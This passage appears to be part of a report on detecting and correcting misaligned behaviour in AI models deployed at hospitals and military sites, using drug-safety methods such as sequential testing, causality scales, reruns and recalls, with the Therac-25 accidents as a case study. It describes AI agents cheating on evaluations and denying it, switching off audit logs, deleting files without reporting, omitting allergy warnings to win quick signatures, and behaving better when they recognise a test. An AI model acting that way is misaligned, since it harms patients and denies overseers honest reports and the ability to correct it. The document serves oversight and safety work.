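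The 80% figure is the weak point because a reviewer would need a very large random sample to measure how many rare cases the monitor misses. The site could plant invented examples among the real transcripts and count how many the monitor flags, but a misaligned model may behave in ways the examples don't cover.

Sampling works much better for common failures that are hard to see. If a model omits 15% of the allergy warnings it should include, reviewing 19 summaries that need a warning gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If an agent deletes a shared folder once in 100,000 uses, a random sample would probably miss the deletion, but users would complain.

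### Testing counts as they accumulate

Once a site can count events, it needs a rule for deciding when there are too many. One suitable test is the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which usually limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) reports that the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of healthcare organisations, applies MaxSPRT to weekly data to monitor new childhood vaccines.

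The test compares the number of events so far, *x*, with the number expected if nothing is wrong, *m*. It assumes that events occur independently and asks how much better an increased rate explains the count than the normal rate does. When *x* is greater than *m*, the logarithm of that ratio is

LLR = *x* ln(*x* / *m*) − (*x* − *m*)

When *x* is no greater than *m*, the LLR is zero, because the test looks only for increases. Suppose a hospital expects four missing allergy warnings in a month and finds ten:

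LLR = 10 × ln(10 / 4) − (10 − 4) = 9.16 − 6 = 3.16

The hospital then compares the result with a critical value, which depends on how long surveillance will continue, measured in expected events, and on the smallest number of events that can trigger a signal. The hospital must choose both before it starts.

| Surveillance ends at | Minimum events for a signal | Critical value | Result for an LLR of 3.16 |
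|---|---|---|---|
| 4 expected events | 1 | 3.245 | No signal |
| 10 expected events | 1 | 3.468 | No signal |
| 10 expected events | 4 | 2.922 | Signal |

Ten events would have been convincing in a single test at the end of the month, since the chance of ten or more when four are expected is only 0.8%. The sequential test requires stronger evidence because the many earlier checks could each have raised a false alarm. The hospital must not choose the last row after seeing the result, because that would undermine the protection against false alarms.

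Without a minimum number of events before a signal, one event can trigger a signal if it comes early enough. If surveillance is planned to last until ten events are expected, a single omission would trigger a signal if it occurred when the hospital expected only 0.01. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six events. Requiring a minimum lowers the critical value for later events and can make detection faster and more likely.

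With a minimum of three events and a limit of ten expected events, the test has a 73% chance of detecting a doubled rate and a 99% chance of detecting a tripled one. When it detects the increase, it does so after an average of 4.1 expected events for a doubled rate and 2.3 for a tripled one. At four expected events a month, that is about a month for the doubled rate and two and a half weeks for the tripled one, which few closed sites could match by waiting for reports.

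### Where an expected rate could come from

MaxSPRT treats the expected number as known, but nobody publishes normal rates of misconduct for AI models. A hospital could estimate a rate from summaries that its doctors wrote without AI for patients with recorded allergies. If 2% of those omitted an allergy, it would expect four omissions in 200 AI-written summaries for such patients.

The hospital would need a large sample of the older summaries. If it found ten omissions in 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to nearly 4%. If the rate were 3%, the hospital should have expected six omissions instead of four, and the LLR for ten omissions would be 1.1, which is too low for a signal under any row of the table.

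The previous version of the model at the same hospital is another possible baseline, but comparing the two would show only whether the new version is worse, not whether both are bad. The developer could also supply a baseline rate from its own service, where it can check large numbers of outputs. That rate may not apply to a hospital with different prompts and software, or to a model that behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

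A fourth possibility is to compare omissions within the same summaries. If the model omits 5% of allergy warnings, which delay a doctor's signature, but only 1% of equally important facts that cause no delay, poor scans are unlikely to explain the difference. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) applies a similar idea to drugs and vaccines. It combines MaxSPRT with a correction for bias. Researchers estimate the bias from outcomes they believe the product does not affect.

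Some conduct, such as falsifying an audit log, needs no baseline because the expected number is zero.

### Software that summarises private conversations

AI developers already analyse conversations on their own services without having employees read them all. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses software to group similar conversations and Claude to label the groups. Dai and colleagues note that Clio is partly meant to find patterns that nobody thought to look for, which a fixed query cannot do. In 2025 Google researchers proposed a version with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the results can reveal about any one conversation. OpenAI studied ChatGPT use that year by having software classify a sample of messages, so that researchers did not have to read them.

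A hospital could run similar software on its own server and release only the descriptions of large groups of conversations. These might show that doctors keep asking the model to restore missing allergies. The method would be poor at finding rare misconduct, because Clio protects privacy partly by leaving out small groups, and a single falsified log would never form a large group. The software also groups conversations by what they appear to be about, and a summary with a missing warning looks much like any other summary.

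These projects studied services that the developers run themselves, so they are evidence that the software works at scale, but not that a closed site would install it or release the results.

### Objections and partial answers

**Patient privacy.** Sentinel operates on behalf of a government agency, and its rules treat its work as public health practice. An AI developer has no such status. Drug companies have a similar problem, and the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA, lets them run studies on part of Sentinel's network. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System* describes the arrangement. A similar intermediary could send AI developers' queries to hospitals and return only totals. Log sampling would still require someone to read patients' records, but a hospital employee who already has access to them could do it.

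**Identification from small counts.** Even totals can expose a person. If a hospital reports 14 omissions across all its wards and 13 outside the burns unit, readers learn that the burns unit had one omission. Organisations often withhold small numbers for this reason. Medicare, for example, generally bars researchers from publishing counts of one to ten. But a developer looking for rare misconduct needs those small numbers.

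Hospitals can avoid this by adding their counts together before anyone outside sees them. The first hospital adds a secret random number to its count and passes on the result. Each of the others adds its own count in turn, and the first hospital then subtracts the random number. Everyone learns the total, but no hospital learns another's count unless two of them share the running totals they saw.

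Classification may prevent a military command from releasing even the number of times it used a model. The command could run MaxSPRT itself and tell the developer only whether the result had crossed the critical value. That yes-or-no answer would reveal very little about the command's work. The developer would not learn what to fix from an alarm, but an alarm would justify sending an investigator with a security clearance. If twenty commands did this with a 5% false-alarm rate, about one would raise an alarm even if the model had no fault, so the first alarm would not be proof of a fault.

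In 2020, MedSun cost about $3.5 million a year, or nearly $12,000 for each of its 300 sites, and employed the equivalent of 20 full-time staff. A large developer could afford that, but a small publisher of open weights might have no revenue from the hospitals that use its model, in which case governments or groups of hospitals would probably have to pay. Log review would be cheaper if sites concentrated on agents that can change records or security settings. Sites should still sample some ordinary work, because nobody knows in advance where a misaligned tendency will appear.

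A registry that records outcomes would never detect an agent that switched off an audit log if the servers kept working, or a summary that left out contrary evidence if its conclusion happened to be right. Log review can find both, provided the logs are intact and the reviewer has the source documents. It is much less useful against a model that picks whichever defensible wording favours a hidden goal, because the slant would show only across hundreds of summaries.

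## Confirming the cause and correcting deployed copies

A signal justifies investigating a model but does not establish that the model caused anything. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, which its publishers warn they have not verified. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The two collections have different criteria, so 44 in 3,607 is not a confirmation rate. A complaint becomes a documented case only when someone establishes what the model did, and a developer that wants to fix the model also has to find out why the model did it.

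### How medicine judges a single case

A patient who gets a rash while taking an antibiotic may be reacting to the drug, to the infection or to another medicine. Many drug regulators judge such cases on a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The assessor considers the timing, other possible causes, whether the rash faded when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge), and whether it came back when the patient restarted it (rechallenge). The last column of the table lists possible equivalents for an AI model that left an allergy out of a summary.

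| WHO-UMC category | Evidence about a drug | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else can explain the event, it fades after dechallenge, and rechallenge confirms it if necessary | The same input on the same weights produces the omission again, and another model in the same system does not |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the event fades after dechallenge | Logs rule out the search tool and the user's instructions, but nobody has rerun the case |
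| Possible | Timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event | The search tool may have failed to retrieve the allergy |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and another cause is plausible | The allergy was missing from the chart before the model read it |
| Conditional | More data are needed or under examination | The hospital is still retrieving the prompt |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | The hospital has deleted the log |

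Rechallenge, which means giving a patient the suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns, can provide strong evidence but is often too dangerous. A doctor would not give penicillin again to a patient whose throat swelled shut the first time. A developer can rerun a model thousands of times without endangering anyone, as long as any tools the model controls are simulated.

### Rerunning the event

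The developer loads weights with the same fingerprint, restores the recorded prompt, documents and settings, and runs the model again. One run is not enough, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If the omission occurs in a fifth of runs, the developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Results can vary slightly even with the randomness turned off, because a busy server may do the same arithmetic in a different order.

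An agent's input includes everything it read during the task, such as messages from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A developer that reran one of these agents without its teammates' messages would probably see good behaviour and wrongly close the investigation.

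Once the developer has reproduced the behaviour, it can change one thing at a time. In this invented investigation of Larch, the fictional open-weight model, each row shows how many of 200 summaries omitted the penicillin allergy:

| Change to the original case | Omissions | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | The behaviour is reproducible |
| Typed text instead of a blurred scan | 28 | Larch is not misreading the scan |
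| Limit of 600 words instead of 300 | 27 | Lack of space is not the cause |
| Supplier's fine-tuning removed | 31 | The tendency comes from the original training |
| Another base model instead of Larch | 2 | The rest of the system is not the cause |
| Prompt says that no doctor has to sign | 4 | The need for a signature matters |

The differences between 27 and 31 could easily be chance, but the falls to 2 and 4 could not.

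### Separating misalignment from error and misuse

To rule out misuse, the developer checks the recorded prompts for an instruction to omit the allergy. To rule out a reading error, it can give Larch the same documents and ask only for a list of the patient's allergies. If Larch names penicillin almost every time, it can find the allergy but is leaving it out of the summary.

The last row of the table points to misalignment, because the omissions depend on a goal that nobody set, which is getting a quick signature. There could still be an innocent explanation, since the unsigned summaries in Larch's training data may have had longer allergy sections. The developer could check whether Larch also leaves out other facts that delay a signature, such as a drug interaction that requires a call to the pharmacy.

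Asking the model for its reasons is much less reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, and that most models would not admit it afterwards. The news site CyberScoop reported that when a user challenged them, models said less than half the time that the rule-breaking was wrong.

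Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges who read transcripts can also be wrong. Efroni therefore plants forbidden shortcuts in the test tasks, and software can reliably detect when an agent uses them. To investigate an agent that switched off an audit log, a developer could build a mock network in which the logging switch records every change, then run the agent there several hundred times. These runs would establish what the agent does, but not why it does it.

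### What one copy reveals about the others

Two copies of a model with the same fingerprint, given the same input and settings, will behave alike apart from chance. This is the main advantage AI has over drugs, where one patient's reaction is a poor guide to another's because patients differ in age, genes and other illnesses. If a developer confirms a fault on its own service, it can therefore warn a hospital or military command that has never reported anything.

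In the earlier calculation, a network of five sites took nearly 17 years to produce three reports. If the developer's own service handled ten million similar uses a month at the same event rate, about 100 misaligned acts would occur there every month. A monitor that caught 80% of them would give the developer about 80 cases to investigate in the first month, and the developer could warn the five sites long before their first report.

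The warning applies only to deployments that run the same weights on similar work. A fault in the commercial version of Claude is a reason to test Claude Gov but does not prove that Claude Gov has the same fault. Local fine-tuning can remove a tendency or make it worse. A tendency that appears only when a model summarises conflicting intelligence reports may never appear in a public service where nobody does that work.

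Findings about one model are a poor guide to another, even when both come from the same developer. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

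| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's three models alone differ by a factor of almost eight, so a report that says only "Gemini" would be of little use. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and open-weight models are the ones that hospitals can run without the developer being able to observe them.

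These rates come from test scenarios, so they do not predict how often a model will falsify a discharge summary. They should still be taken seriously because cheating on unimportant tasks may foreshadow worse conduct on important ones, an argument reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour.

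### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in an investigation because it has worked out that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Later models are probably better at this. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

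Signs of scrutiny in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour substantially. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with one that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A developer that adds such a warning while trying to reproduce a fault could easily make the fault disappear.

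Rerunning the recorded input largely avoids this problem, because the model reads the same text it read at the hospital. The model can still recognise the test from simulated tools if, for example, a mock server contains no old files. A classified site usually cannot release its input, and an invented substitute is easier to recognise. Suppose a model omits contrary evidence in 15% of real cases but never does so when it recognises a test. Twenty reruns of the real input would have a 4% chance of missing the fault. If the model recognised the substitute in 70% of runs, that chance would rise to 40%. Failing to reproduce the fault with invented material is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound, and the site should repeat the test on its own network with the original documents.

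### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses. Eleven of the machines were in use, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

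The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, and equipment in the beam's path converted it to X-rays and spread them out. Earlier models had hardware that prevented the strong beam from firing without this equipment in place, but AECL relied mainly on software to do this in the Therac-25.

The first known victim was a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who felt intense heat during treatment in June 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread the beam, and its engineers told him three days later that this was impossible. The hospital had disabled the printout of treatment data, so it had no record to check their answer against. After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It blamed a faulty switch, altered the switch and announced that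 the machine was at least 100,000 times safer.

In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. AECL replied to the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

In March 1986 the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so she pressed a key to continue. He had received a fatal overdose. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the message and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into use, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal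 overdose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen then showed an electron treatment, but the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength without the equipment that made it safe. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type. The company then measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

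Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator* preserves Hager's instructions, which fit in one paragraph and list every key to press. A developer needs this kind of evidence from a closed site. AECL had the machine's code and far more engineers, but only the hospital had an operator who typed that fast and remembered what she had done. AECL repeatedly concluded that there was no fault because it could not reproduce one. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it tested a model without the hospital's prompt.

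The discovery also helped users of a related machine, the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his blew fuses whenever new students practised on it, and he traced this to the same software bug. The bug had killed patients in Texas, but it only blew fuses in Chicago because the Therac-20 still had independent hardware protection. Likewise, a model with the same weights can be harmless at a site that checks every allergy against the chart and dangerous at one that does not.

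### Notices and recalls

In April 1986 AECL sent Therac-25 users a letter telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the switch. The FDA rejected this notice in a reply that Leveson and Turner quote, objecting that it described neither the defect nor the danger and implied that the inconvenience to operators mattered more than disabling the key. AECL's August 1985 letter about the Hamilton accident had not mentioned that a patient was hurt. Hospitals that received AECL's letters had little reason to re-examine their own unexplained injuries.

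A notice about an AI model should give the fingerprint of the weights, describe the behaviour and what triggers it, and include a test case that sites can run themselves. It should also tell sites which old records to check. If Larch omits allergies from summaries that need a signature, a hospital has to find the patients whose summaries it has already sent out.

The FDA classifies recalls by danger. It put the Hamilton recall in Class II, where serious harm is unlikely, and the 1987 recall in Class I, where serious harm or death is reasonably probable. A recall need not remove the product. AECL, for example, modified the machines where they stood. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between the authorisation of an AI medical device and its recall. Recalls affected 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of software-only devices. Software-only devices may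 be recalled less often because they are safer or because their faults are harder to notice.

Drug regulators can withdraw a product, often on limited evidence. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that anecdotal reports were the supporting evidence in 72% of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of cases took between one and 15 years. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

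Regulators did not always act quickly after deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) found that more than two years passed between the first reported death and withdrawal in 47% of cases. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a shorter median of about one year, counted from the first report that pointed towards withdrawal. It also describes milder measures, which are more common. A third of the Spanish alerts restricted how doctors could use the drug, while withdrawals follow only about 5–7% of safety alerts. Before it had fully explained a fault, a developer could similarly advise hospitals to stop using a model for discharge summaries but keep it for letters.

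### Replacing the model

Deployed copies of Claude do not change, so Anthropic would have to train a new model to correct a fault, and the Department of War would test it before use. Sites need protection in the meantime. Adding an instruction to the prompt is quick but unreliable. In the experiment by Kouremetis, the strictest prompt reduced cheating overall but increased it in four models, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Removing an agent's permission to change the audit log is safer because it works whatever the agent tries to do.

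The Therac-25 accidents show why such independent protection matters. In January 1987, while AECL was still revising its plan to fix the Tyler fault, a different software fault caused an overdose of a second patient in Yakima. The FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. In February, 20 months after the first accident, it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final plan, in July, included hardware that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

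Customers also have good reason to test the repair themselves. Leveson and Turner describe an FDA reviewer who noticed that AECL's test data appeared to prove its correction did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. A repaired AI model could pass the developer's tests because it had learned the test cases, or because training had taught it to hide the behaviour. The deployer should keep some test cases secret from the developer and compare the old and new models on them. It should also store the old weights, in case someone later discovers another harmed patient.

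Replacing the weights may not be enough for agents that work in teams. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. Many agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. A site should therefore remove examples of the misconduct from the messages and saved notes that the new agents will read.

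### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that removes an open-weight model from its download page cannot delete the copies users already have. Users may have put them on other websites, compressed them or built new models from them, and a copy on an air-gapped network cannot check for updates. Drug withdrawals have a milder version of this problem. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that some countries have banned and others still list as essential.

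The developer can still notify people who are likely to know where the copies are. The hosting site can put a warning on the model's page and contact accounts that downloaded it. Companies that sell tools built on the model can tell their customers, and the FDA or ECRI can alert hospitals. Publishers of fine-tuned versions need a warning too, because their users may not know which model those versions were built from.

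None of these routes will reach a hospital that downloaded the model anonymously and built its own tool. A public list of faulty models, with the fingerprints of their weights, would help. Each site could download the whole list and compare it with its own files, so it would not have to tell anyone which model it used. A classified network could import the list through a data diode without sending anything out. The list would also need to name base models, to cover compressed and fine-tuned copies. Someone at each site would have to be responsible for checking it.
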